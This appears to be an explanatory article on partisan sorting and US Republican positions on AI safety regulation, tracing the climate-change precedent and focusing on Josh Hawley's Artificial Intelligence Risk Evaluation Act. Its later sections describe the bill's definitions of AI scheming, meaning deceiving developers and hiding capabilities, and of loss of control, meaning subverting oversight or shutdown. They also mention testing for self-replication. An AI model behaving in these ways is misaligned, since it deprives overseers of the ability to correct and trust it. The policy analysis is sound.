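# Republican and populist-right concern about AI as evidence against partisan sorting

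## Partisan sorting and the parties' positions on AI before 2025

Artificial intelligence entered US national politics in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senators held hearings on AI, President Joe Biden signed a long executive order about it, and in 2024 the Republican Party included a paragraph on it in its platform. Neither party yet had a settled view on how dangerous AI was or how far government should control it. Many people who worried about catastrophic AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control) expected Republicans to come to oppose safety rules and Democrats to support them. Political scientists call this partisan sorting, and they know a fair amount about how it happens from watching it on other issues, including abortion and climate change.

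### Sorting and polarization

Partisan sorting is the process by which party membership comes to predict a person's position on an issue. Once an issue has sorted, knowing that someone votes Republican is enough for a good guess at what that person thinks about it. Polarization is a movement of positions toward opposite extremes, and it can happen with or without sorting. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, separates the two with an imaginary electorate of 300 people:

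| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| Sorting alone | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |
| Polarization alone | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| Both together | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives |

In a country of 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives, pure sorting moves people between parties but leaves the size of each ideological group unchanged. Pure polarization eliminates the moderates, but 30 percent of each party still disagrees with the rest, so party is no better a guide to opinion than before.

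Real electorates sort in several ways. A liberal Republican can adopt conservative views, join the Democrats, or die and be replaced by a younger Republican who was always conservative. The research that Fiorina reviews suggests that people change their opinions to fit their party more often than they change parties to fit their opinions, although one study of abortion found more party switching. In Congress, few members change their views or their party, so the parties sort as new members replace old ones.

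Scholars disagree about how much of this sorting has also been polarization. Fiorina thinks the American public has sorted without polarizing. Levendusky argues similarly in *The Partisan Sort* that a small minority of voters moved toward the extremes, but the larger change was that liberals gathered in one party and conservatives in the other. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a rejoinder to Fiorina, uses survey data to argue that Americans grew more polarized as they grew better sorted, and that both changes are part of the same phenomenon. This debate doesn't have to be settled for a single new issue such as AI, because the parties could sort on AI while most voters held mild opinions about it, and the whole country could become far more frightened of AI without sorting.

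### How leaders, donors and voters sort an issue

Politicians and activists usually divide over an issue first, and the attentive part of the public notices and divides later and less sharply. Fiorina treats this as one of the better established findings in the field. On abortion, the delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The average views of ordinary Democrats and Republicans began to separate in the same direction only after 1992, and even then many voters in each party disagreed with its platform on abortion.

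Party leaders influence voters through elite cues, which are signals from leaders or media figures about what position the party's supporters should take. Few people have the time or training to judge a technical question for themselves. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, describes how they rely on trusted figures instead, so that a "hard" issue, which seems to require expertise, becomes an "easy" one to which people react by habit and loyalty. Supporters also influence politicians. Activists and primary voters can punish a politician who departs from the party's position, and donors can fund those efforts, which gives other politicians a reason to send the approved cue whatever they privately believe.

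### Climate change as a worked case

Environmental protection initially had broad support in both parties. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against, and only one House member did not support them. Guber recounts that support was still broad in 1990, when Congress expanded the act by 401 votes to 25 in the House and with 89 senators in favour. Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, was one of the 89, and Jim Inhofe, then a House member from Oklahoma, co-sponsored the bill. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea of global warming.

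Voters of the two parties also started with similar views on global warming. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 when its effects will begin. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016) tracked the answers by party up to 2016 in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports answers up to March 2026.

| Share saying the effects have already begun | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
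|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 points |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 points |

The gap had already opened by 2008, mostly because Democrats rose 24 points while Republicans fell six. An issue can therefore sort by party even when the more sceptical party's views barely change. Republicans declined later and unevenly, reaching a low of 29 percent in 2010, recovering by 2016 and falling again since. Their views on the cause of warming did change a lot. In 2001 Gallup found that 52 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats blamed human activity more than nature, and in 2026 the figures were 28 and 90 percent.

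The elite cues came before most of this. During the 1990s conservative groups fought the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and they attacked both the science and the cost. But in 2008 the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, could still run an advertisement praising his own record on global warming. Anchorage Daily News' *How the GOP came to view climate change as fake science* (2017) traces how that position came to hurt Republicans politically. In July 2008 Americans for Prosperity, an activist group funded by the oil-refining billionaires Charles and David Koch, began asking politicians to sign a pledge against any climate law that raised net government revenue. By election day in 2010, 165 members of Congress and candidates had signed, and so had 83 of the 92 newcomers who won seats. Republicans who took climate change seriously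 lost donations or drew primary challengers. Fred Upton of Michigan removed references to climate change from his website while he was competing for a committee chairmanship, which he won. Richard Lugar of Indiana, a six-term senator, lost his primary in 2012. He and his opponents both thought his climate views had played a crucial part, though he gave other reasons too.

Money and local interest are also part of this account, since several Republican leaders came from coal states whose voters stood to lose from climate laws. But there is fairly good evidence that cues from party leaders had a separate effect. Dunlap and colleagues found the widest party gaps among the best educated. In polls from 2001 to 2008, Republicans and Democrats without a college degree differed by 15 points on whether warming had begun, compared with 30 points among graduates. In 2009 to 2016, the gaps were 29 and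 45 points. This pattern is hard to explain if the division came from ignorance of the science, but it fits the finding of Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, that voters sort on warming only as they learn what their leaders think. Party leaders are evidently not the source of every conservative belief, however. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely doubted climate change more, but that attention to the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution.

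Voters can respond as strongly to cues from the opposing party as to cues from their own. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. They found that rising climate scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated more with statements by Democratic leaders than with those by Republican leaders. Because correlations over time cannot establish causation, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. They interpreted the combined results as a backlash in which Republicans heard Democrats champion the climate cause and backed away from it. Similarly, Tim Phillips, who ran Americans for Prosperity, said that President Obama's decision to regulate power plants by executive authority, after Congress had refused to pass a law, "hardened and broadened"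 Republican opposition.

### Shared concern in the Senate, 2023

AI had none of this history when the Senate took it up. On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two other witnesses. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill. Blumenthal described the senators' approach as "very deeply and broadly bipartisan". That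 approach extended to discussing a new institution. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, both discussed the merits of a national AI regulator, an idea Altman supported.

The senators had different fears about AI. Blumenthal spoke of disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud, and called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare. Hawley focused on liberty and on whether AI would serve the American people or "the power of the few". Nobody at the hearing had to vote on a bill, so expressing general alarm committed them to little. Still, the transcript shows that in the spring of 2023 a Republican could voice grave worry about AI in public without any visible penalty.

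### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The part closest to catastrophic risk concerned "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were models that might help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

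Companies developing these models had to report to the federal government on how they protected the model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm, including any tests of a model's ability to replicate itself. Until officials wrote a more detailed definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

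These duties to test and disclose covered only the largest systems. The order as a whole was much broader, and a Republican who had no objection to testing for bioweapons could still dislike a good deal of it. Biden listed eight principles, among them support for workers and collective bargaining, consumer protection, privacy, and "advancing equity and civil rights", with a reference to his earlier order on racial equity. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order's early results included guidance on how federal agencies should use AI in matters such as government benefits, and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs.

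### The Republican answer in 2024

Donald Trump gave his party its cue within five weeks of the order. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, he promised to cancel it and, on his first day back in office, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *From 'Mitigating Risks' to Ensuring 'Industry Leadership'* (2024) could not identify which part of the order he regarded as censorship.

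The pledge then went into the party's platform, which convention delegates adopted on 15 July 2024. The Republican Party (2024) placed its two-sentence paragraph on AI under the heading "Champion Innovation", between cryptocurrency and space. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place they offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump did not explain "Human Flourishing" in his acceptance speech, as the Center for AI Policy noted soon afterwards in *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024). By the end of January 2025, the Federal Register (2025) listed the order as revoked.

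The Republican platform's paragraph on AI gave a clear cue about Biden but a vague one about AI. It did not deny that advanced AI could be dangerous. Trump himself had told an interviewer in 2024 that AI was "very dangerous" and "so scary", as ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations* recalled after the election. Part of the Republican objection was to how Biden had made AI policy. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, said in its *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the platform was an unsurprising backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree. Obama's critics had said much the same of his power-plant rules. The backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe depends on a Democratic president making an issue his own, as Biden had done with AI.

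Donors were also starting to take sides. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms, announced large donations to Trump's political committees. They named Biden's AI order as one reason, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Implications of a Trump Administration for AI Policy*, though they had also invested heavily in cryptocurrency and expected Trump to regulate it lightly. Andreessen and Horowitz belong to the tech right, a group of right-wing investors, founders and officials who favour rapid AI development and light regulation. Trump's coalition also contained the populist right, which claims to defend ordinary people against elites, including the largest American technology companies, known as Big Tech.

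In 2024 the two groups could still agree about AI rules. Senator JD Vance of Ohio, whom Trump chose as his running mate that July, praised Lina Khan, the Democratic appointee who was bringing antitrust cases against the largest technology companies. He also accused those companies of exaggerating the risks of AI to win regulations that would stifle their smaller competitors. On that view, hostility to Big Tech was a reason to oppose AI safety rules.

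Republicans in Congress did not yet have a common position on AI. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in the week of the November 2024 election that some of Trump's advisers strongly opposed regulation, while others, especially Elon Musk, were very worried about AI and wanted governments to act. Ted Cruz, a critic of AI rules, was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. John Thune, one of the favourites to lead the Senate Republicans, had a bipartisan AI bill of his own. Congress had passed no AI law, so there were few votes to measure a party division by.

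In the available polling, voters were less divided on AI than the party platforms. The Center for AI Safety, a research group that wanted the issue to stay bipartisan, cited a mid-2024 poll in which majorities of both Republicans and Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question measured general attitudes rather than support for a particular law. Climate opinion looked much the same in 1997, when four points separated Republicans and Democrats, and a poll taken that early cannot show whether an issue will never divide voters by party or whether they have yet to hear cues from party leaders.

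## The prediction that Republicans would oppose AI safety rules

In early 2023, few people could say which side each party would take on AI. Jacob Stern laid out the possibilities that April in *The Atlantic*, in an article that Low (2023) reprinted as *Why Public Disputes About AI Have Been Mostly Non-Partisan. So Far*. Democrats might fear AI as they feared pandemics and climate change, or support it out of respect for science. Republicans might resist it as a threat to established ways of life, or welcome it because they disliked regulation. Both parties might refuse to regulate for fear of losing to China. By late 2024, many people in AI safety, the field that works to prevent catastrophes from AI, had come to expect Republicans to oppose safety rules and Democrats to support them.

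### Who predicted it, and when

The earliest warnings of a partisan split over AI did not specify which party would oppose safety rules. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who had previously studied cognitive biases, published *AI scares and changing public beliefs* in 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss catastrophic AI risk. Herd expected alarming incidents with AI systems to change public opinion, and worried that AI would then divide the public as climate change had. Herd suspected that this happens because people gain socially from sharing the beliefs of those around them, and so look harder for arguments on their own side. In 2023 the public's beliefs about AI were still weak and did not follow political lines, so Herd saw a chance to avoid such a divide.

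In late 2024, another participant on the forum predicted that the bipartisan consensus would collapse within several years if AI kept progressing. Republicans would become accelerationists (people who want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits), and Democrats would move toward the safety camp. Herd replied that this sounded plausible and that liberals already did most of the talking about bias, deepfakes and the harms of chatbots.

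Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, predicted that Republicans' position on AI safety would depend on who won the 2024 presidential election. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, another site where people discuss catastrophic risk, Rosenblatt described a week of meetings in Washington with Republican members of Congress and their staff, who were very concerned about catastrophic AI risk when someone approached them in the right way. Rosenblatt saw a decent chance that Republicans would turn against AI safety if Kamala Harris won, because they would class it with "woke" causes. If Trump won, Rosenblatt saw a good chance that his administration would take the lead on AI and Republicans would "fall in line". Rosenblatt compared this with the COVID-19 vaccine, arguing that fewer Republicans would have opposed it if Trump had won in 2020, because they would have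 thought of it as Trump's.

Harris lost, so nobody can test the pessimistic half of this forecast. The other half assumes that Republicans follow Trump, and they could follow him in opposing safety rules as easily as in supporting them.

By October 2025, forecasters could draw on the first months of Trump's second term. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Sanders and Schneier 2025) described a House subcommittee hearing that April at which Republicans, following the Trump administration, cast doubt on any regulation of the AI industry, while Democrats stressed consumer protection and the concentration of corporate power. Sanders and Schneier called these arguably the "natural positions" of the two parties. The gap they expected to widen, however, was in the use of AI for campaigning, where Republicans were ahead. They also cited a June poll in which voters in the two parties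 were about equally concerned about AI, and thought the next stage of polarization would probably depend on unpredictable events. Their article is therefore weaker support for the prediction than it might seem.

### Forecasts that pointed the other way

Odd anon, a pseudonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that if the issue did polarize, the right would probably be the side that favoured safety. Odd anon cited two polls. In an Ipsos poll, 70 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters agreed that the uncontrollable effects of AI could put the future of humankind at risk. In a Monmouth University poll, 31 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats were very worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and another 31 percent of each party were somewhat worried. Odd anon thought the tilt was less obvious among politicians,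 but pointed out that Rishi Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen and Benjamin Netanyahu were all on the right of their own political systems.

Those polls measured worry, which may not lead to support for rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican officials supported government regulation of AI significantly less than Democratic officials did. Republican voters could therefore be more worried about AI than Democratic voters even if Republican officials were less willing to regulate it.

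The point about foreign leaders has not held up well either. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines what politicians in 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Conservative parties favoured adopting AI, and so did radical-right parties, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. The speeches give no sign that right-wing parties abroad are more cautious than others. However, speeches about jobs are poor evidence of what a party thinks about catastrophic risk, and these speeches made up less than one percent of all speeches even in 2026.

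Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a more developed case in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* in November 2024. He argued that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously, because the Biden administration had attached so many other causes to the subject. For example, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, recommended that companies developing or using AI consult environmental groups, civil society organizations, affected communities and others about trade-offs involving equity, the planet and the economy. Some state bills then cited this voluntary guidance as a minimum standard. Ball thought this broad approach left little room for technical work on the gravest dangers and had already turned many Republicans against AI safety. He argued that a Republican administration could hire good technical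 people and let them study those dangers with the AI companies. He added that Trump had voiced concern about AI and was close to Musk, who had surely made the case for worrying about it.

Ball called this an analysis of an opportunity rather than a "prediction", and said it would not happen by default. Ball regarded catastrophic risk as a scientific question that did not yet justify strict regulation, and expected the administration to be sceptical of rules in its wider AI policy. Republicans could do everything Ball hoped for and fund a lot of safety research, yet still oppose safety rules. Ball and the pessimists disagreed mainly about whether Republicans would take the danger seriously, and much less about whether they would legislate.

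Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, also expected less change. It argued in November 2024 that radical deregulation would be difficult because there was little to remove beyond the reporting duties in Biden's order. Republicans seemed most eager to cut language about equity, which made little difference to AI developers. Air Street Press added, calling this speculation, that Democratic states might pass more ambitious laws if companies and voters nevertheless saw Washington as deregulating.

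### The reasoning behind the prediction

The simplest reason to expect Republican opposition is that Republicans generally favour free markets. Consistent with this, Republicans among the local officials were also less keen on retraining workers who lose jobs to AI, taxing companies that use robots and auditing hiring software for bias. In 2022 and 2023 party leaders had only begun to take positions on AI, so these officials were probably applying their general views about government rather than following their leaders. But as Air Street Press noted, some of the most aggressive advocates of regulating Big Tech were Republicans who suspected it of political bias.

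Another reason is that AI safety looked left-wing. Rosenblatt asked how Democrats would feel about the cause if it also meant banning gay marriage. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published after Trump's victory, AE Studio warned that the right might dismiss all safety concerns as "woke AI". In the company's earlier survey of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time) and alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems act as people intend), more than 98 percent did not identify as conservative. AE Studio also pointed to a recent letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, which five Democrats and no Republicans had signed. It suspected that both parties would have signed such a letter six to eight months earlier. That guess is about a single letter, and AE Studio was promoting its own line of research to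 Republican policymakers at the time.

If this appearance were the only problem, Republicans should object much less to safety rules than to rules about discrimination. The surveys of local officials only modestly support this. The estimated party gap on rules to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair was about four-fifths as large as the gap on bias audits for hiring. The word "fair" may have put off some Republicans, so the comparison doesn't fully separate safety from discrimination, but a general dislike of regulation probably explains part of the gap on safety rules.

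Parties also tend to oppose what their rivals adopt, as Merkley and Stecula found on climate. The prediction therefore depends less on the 2024 result than Rosenblatt's comment implies. Under Harris, Republicans might have rejected safety rules because a Democratic president wanted them. Under a Republican president who promotes AI, Democrats have a reason to demand more rules, which would also leave Democrats supporting them and Republicans opposed. Sanders and Schneier saw an early example in the Democrats' response to the Trump administration's use of AI in government. A large bloc of congressional Democrats called for DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, to stop using AI, while still supporting AI that complied with existing laws.

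Voters may react to a change of president too. *Support for AI Development* (2024), an automated daily survey of Americans, found higher average support among Republicans than among Democrats starting in December 2024, the month after the election. It proposes a hypothesis for further study, that people's support for powerful new technologies depends on how much power their own party holds. If so, the gap could shrink or reverse when the other party takes office.

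The last assumption concerns money. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, told Stern in 2023 that he worried about AI companies trying to defeat bipartisan regulation by giving heavily to one party. Kyle Saunders, a political scientist, thinks something like this has since happened. He argues in *AIPolitics 18* that both parties contain factions for and against AI, but that the Republicans who favour it act together more effectively because they share donors and direct access to the administration. However, donations do not always divide the parties on an issue. If AI companies gave equally to both parties, the money would pull both toward light regulation and leave the gap between them unchanged.

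AI's effect on jobs could divide the parties even without donor influence. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI and Big Tech over job losses, and Republicans to defend their coalition by pointing to blue-collar job growth and good economic news.

### Four versions of the prediction

The prediction that Republicans will oppose AI safety rules could be about every Republican, the average Republican legislator, the party's leaders or Republican voters. One senator's speech supporting such rules can refute the first version, but it is little evidence against the others.

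To see how much evidence each claim can withstand, suppose a researcher scores 100 members of Congress from each party on a scale from 1 (a sceptic who wants strict rules for AI) to 5 (a booster who wants almost none). Every Democrat scores 2, while 80 Republicans score 4 and 20 score 1.

The claim about every Republican is now false, as it would be with even one dissenter. The Republican average is (80 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 3.4, which is 1.4 points above the Democratic average. Guessing that every Republican is a booster and every Democrat is a sceptic would put 180 of the 200 members on the correct side of the midpoint. Without knowing the members' parties, the best guess would be that everyone is a sceptic, which would be right for 120. The table shows what happens as the number of Republican dissenters grows.

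| Republicans scoring 1 | Republicans scoring 4 | Republican average | Difference from Democrats | Correct guesses using party | Correct guesses calling everyone a sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 3.4 | +1.4 | 180 | 120 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 67 | 33 | 1.99 | −0.01 | 133 | 167 |

With 50 dissenters, a member's party no longer helps predict which side they are on, although all the boosters are still Republicans. The average Republican is still half a point closer to the boosters than the average Democrat is. With these numbers, it takes 67 dissenters to refute the claim about the average legislator. The real Congress seems closer to the case with 20, since NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classed as critical fewer than 15 percent of the Republicans it could place in mid-2026.

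The Democrats' scores matter as much as the Republicans'. Suppose instead that both parties split evenly, with 50 members at 2 and 50 at 4. Both averages are 3, and guessing by party gets 100 of the 200 members right, no better than a coin toss. Half the Republicans are boosters, as in the table's row with 50 dissenters, but now half the Democrats are too. A list of Republican critics, however long, is therefore not enough to show that opinion on AI isn't sorted by party. If every Republican scored 2 and every Democrat scored 4, the issue would be perfectly sorted in the direction that Odd anon expected.

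Party leaders are few, but they have more influence than other members. If the president and the Republican leaders in Congress all scored 4, while 60 of the 100 Republican legislators scored 1 and 40 scored 4, the legislators' average would be 2.2 and most of them would want strict rules. The claim about leaders would still be true, and congressional leaders could keep a bill from reaching the floor or the president could veto it. Only the leaders' own actions could refute the claim, for instance if the president signed and enforced binding safety rules.

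Leaders can also change the other scores. In the example of the Congress with 20 Republican dissenters, if the president moves from 4 to 2 and the 80 boosters follow, the Republican average drops from 3.4 to 1.8. That is below the Democratic average, even though the dissenters have persuaded nobody. A party whose members defer to one person can reverse its position quickly, so a correct forecast about its average member can soon go out of date.

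Voters can disagree with their legislators for years. The Ipsos and Monmouth polls contradict any claim that Republican voters worried less than Democrats at the time, but they don't show whether Republicans wanted rules. Refuting the claim about voters would take polls over several years in which Republicans want safety rules at least as much as Democrats do. One early poll is not enough, as the climate figures from 1997 showed, and opinions of AI companies have already begun to divide by party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later.

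Whether Republican voters will follow their leaders on AI depends on what drives partisan sorting. Saunders contrasts two accounts. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in *Issue Evolution* (1989) that party leaders took new positions on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and a co-author, Alan Abramowitz, put more weight on voters, who recognized which party matched their existing views once party leaders had made their positions clear. If Carmines and Stimson's account holds for AI, Republican voters will adopt their leaders' position. If Saunders is right, Republicans who distrust AI may continue to distrust it, and those who care enough may look for another party.

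### Why costly dissent is stronger evidence than talk

Anyone counting Republican dissenters has to decide what qualifies as dissent. The Republicans who expressed alarm at the Senate hearing in May 2023 risked little, and those who met privately with AE Studio risked even less. A politician who wants good publicity, or wants to please a visitor, has a reason to sound worried about AI even if they would never support a safety rule.

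A vote for AI safety rules that carries political risk is better evidence of sincere support than criticism of AI companies that carries none. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 Republican legislators sincerely want safety rules. Criticizing AI companies is popular and safe, so all 20 do it, along with 40 of the others. Only a third of these 60 critics are sincere. Then a safety bill comes to a vote, and the president and several large donors oppose it. Fifteen of the sincere members vote for it anyway, as do five others for reasons of their own. Three-quarters of these 20 supporters are sincere, because the political risk deterred most of the insincere critics but few of the sincere ones.

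Richard Lugar may have lost his Senate seat partly because he dissented on climate change. A Republican who dissents on AI might have to defy the president, and might lose donations or draw a primary challenger. Sponsoring a bill that will never get a vote is much less risky. Joining a vote that nearly the whole party supports is also much less risky, because leaders cannot punish everyone.

Any political loss should be measured after subtracting the benefits, since a senator who loses a technology donor but gains the support of voters angry at AI companies may be better off overall. Counting only votes that hurt members politically also misses some supporters of safety rules. In the invented example, five members who wanted safety rules voted against the bill, and a researcher who looked only at the vote would have counted them as opponents. A speech can also influence voters as an elite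 cue, even if the senator loses nothing by giving it.

A politically risky vote also doesn't reveal a member's motive. A Republican who defies party leaders to defend a state's right to pass its own AI laws, or to protect children from chatbots, has shown that they care about that cause, but they may never have thought about humans losing control of AI.

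## Fear of losing control of AI: Josh Hawley and federal testing of advanced models

In 2023 Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the atom bomb. In September 2025 he introduced a bill to have the federal government test the most powerful AI systems for signs that humans could lose control of them. The bill is the most direct evidence against the prediction of partisan sorting, because it concerns catastrophic AI risk itself.

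### Hawley's record from 2023 to 2025

Four months after the May 2023 Senate hearing, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework for AI legislation. It called for an independent body to license companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, and for a right to sue when AI causes harm. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, Hawley's office later described the framework as guardrails to protect consumers. The framework was an outline with no legal text, so supporting it committed the two senators to little.

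In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill to bar AI companies from training models on copyrighted works. The same year, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue when the systems harm them. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the manufacturer. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* lists other proposals of his, including limits on minors' access to chatbots, disclosure of layoffs caused by AI and restrictions on AI collaboration with China. Hawley also opposed Ted Cruz's attempts to pass a federal moratorium that would bar states from enacting or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years.

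Little of this concerns catastrophic risk. Hawley told Axios that his belief in regulation hardened after he talked to parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. The text of his testing bill goes a good deal further than his office's announcement of it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presents the bill as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. His comments to Axios, and to some extent this description, could make the bill look like one more attack on Big Tech by a senator who already disliked it.

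### What the Risk Evaluation Act would require

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced" AI system for commercial use. A system is advanced if it was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start the training run. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the bill until Congress approved a new definition.

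The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation program. Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include:

- the system's code and the data used to train it
- the model weights
- the interface or other software through which the system runs
- detailed information about the training and the model's design.

The department would then test systems for "adverse AI incidents". Its testers would have to match or exceed the methods people use in the real world to get around a model's safety restrictions. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. Developers would receive a report on the risks found in their systems.

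A developer must take part in the testing and supply what the department requests, and it may not deploy its system until it does. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing an open-source model. The penalty for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had performed alarmingly in the tests, unless Congress passed another law to stop it.

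The secretary would have to send Congress the first recommendations for such a law within 360 days. These would have to propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The 2023 framework had proposed licensing outright, but the bill made it a recommendation that Congress could ignore. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

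The bill's definitions tie it to catastrophic risk. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that pursues goals its designers did not intend, or that subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down. "Scheming behavior" means deceiving the system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The program would have to help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity". Some of the drafting is loose, since the definition of loss of control also covers a system that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a lot of ordinary faulty software. Adverse incidents also include serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, so a populist could support the bill without believing that AI could escape human control. But the definition of scheming suggests a concern with AI itself, because a senator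 who only wanted to punish Big Tech would have little need for it.

Free-market critics saw the bill as regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about industrial security rules, noted that the bill would give the Energy Department no power to regulate developers and no new money. It still called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because developers would have to supply information or pay the fine. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) complained that more Republicans were echoing Democrats' warnings about AI, and objected that the department could nationalize AI if it judged certain dangers likely enough. That overstates the text, which asks the department only to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Any takeover would need separate legal authority.

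Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. It is modest in that it could not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. But requiring companies to give the government their model weights on request is a much larger demand, and goes beyond the duty in Biden's order to report how they protected those weights. Anyone who expected Republicans to oppose AI safety rules in 2024 would have expected them to oppose this bill.

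### Two Republican supporters and no vote

Blumenthal was the bill's only cosponsor for nearly six months. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill tracker run by a physics organization, listed one Democratic cosponsor and no Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee joined in March 2026, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News reported in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Blackburn sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill, and chairs a subcommittee. According to the blog, her support might give the bill enough influence to be considered, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. A draft AI bill from Blackburn's office also includes an evaluation program with the same name as Hawley's and makes participation mandatory. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on Hawley's bill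 since it was referred to the committee on the day he introduced it.

The bill got more attention in September 2026, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders the following week to ask for a vote. They argued that attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

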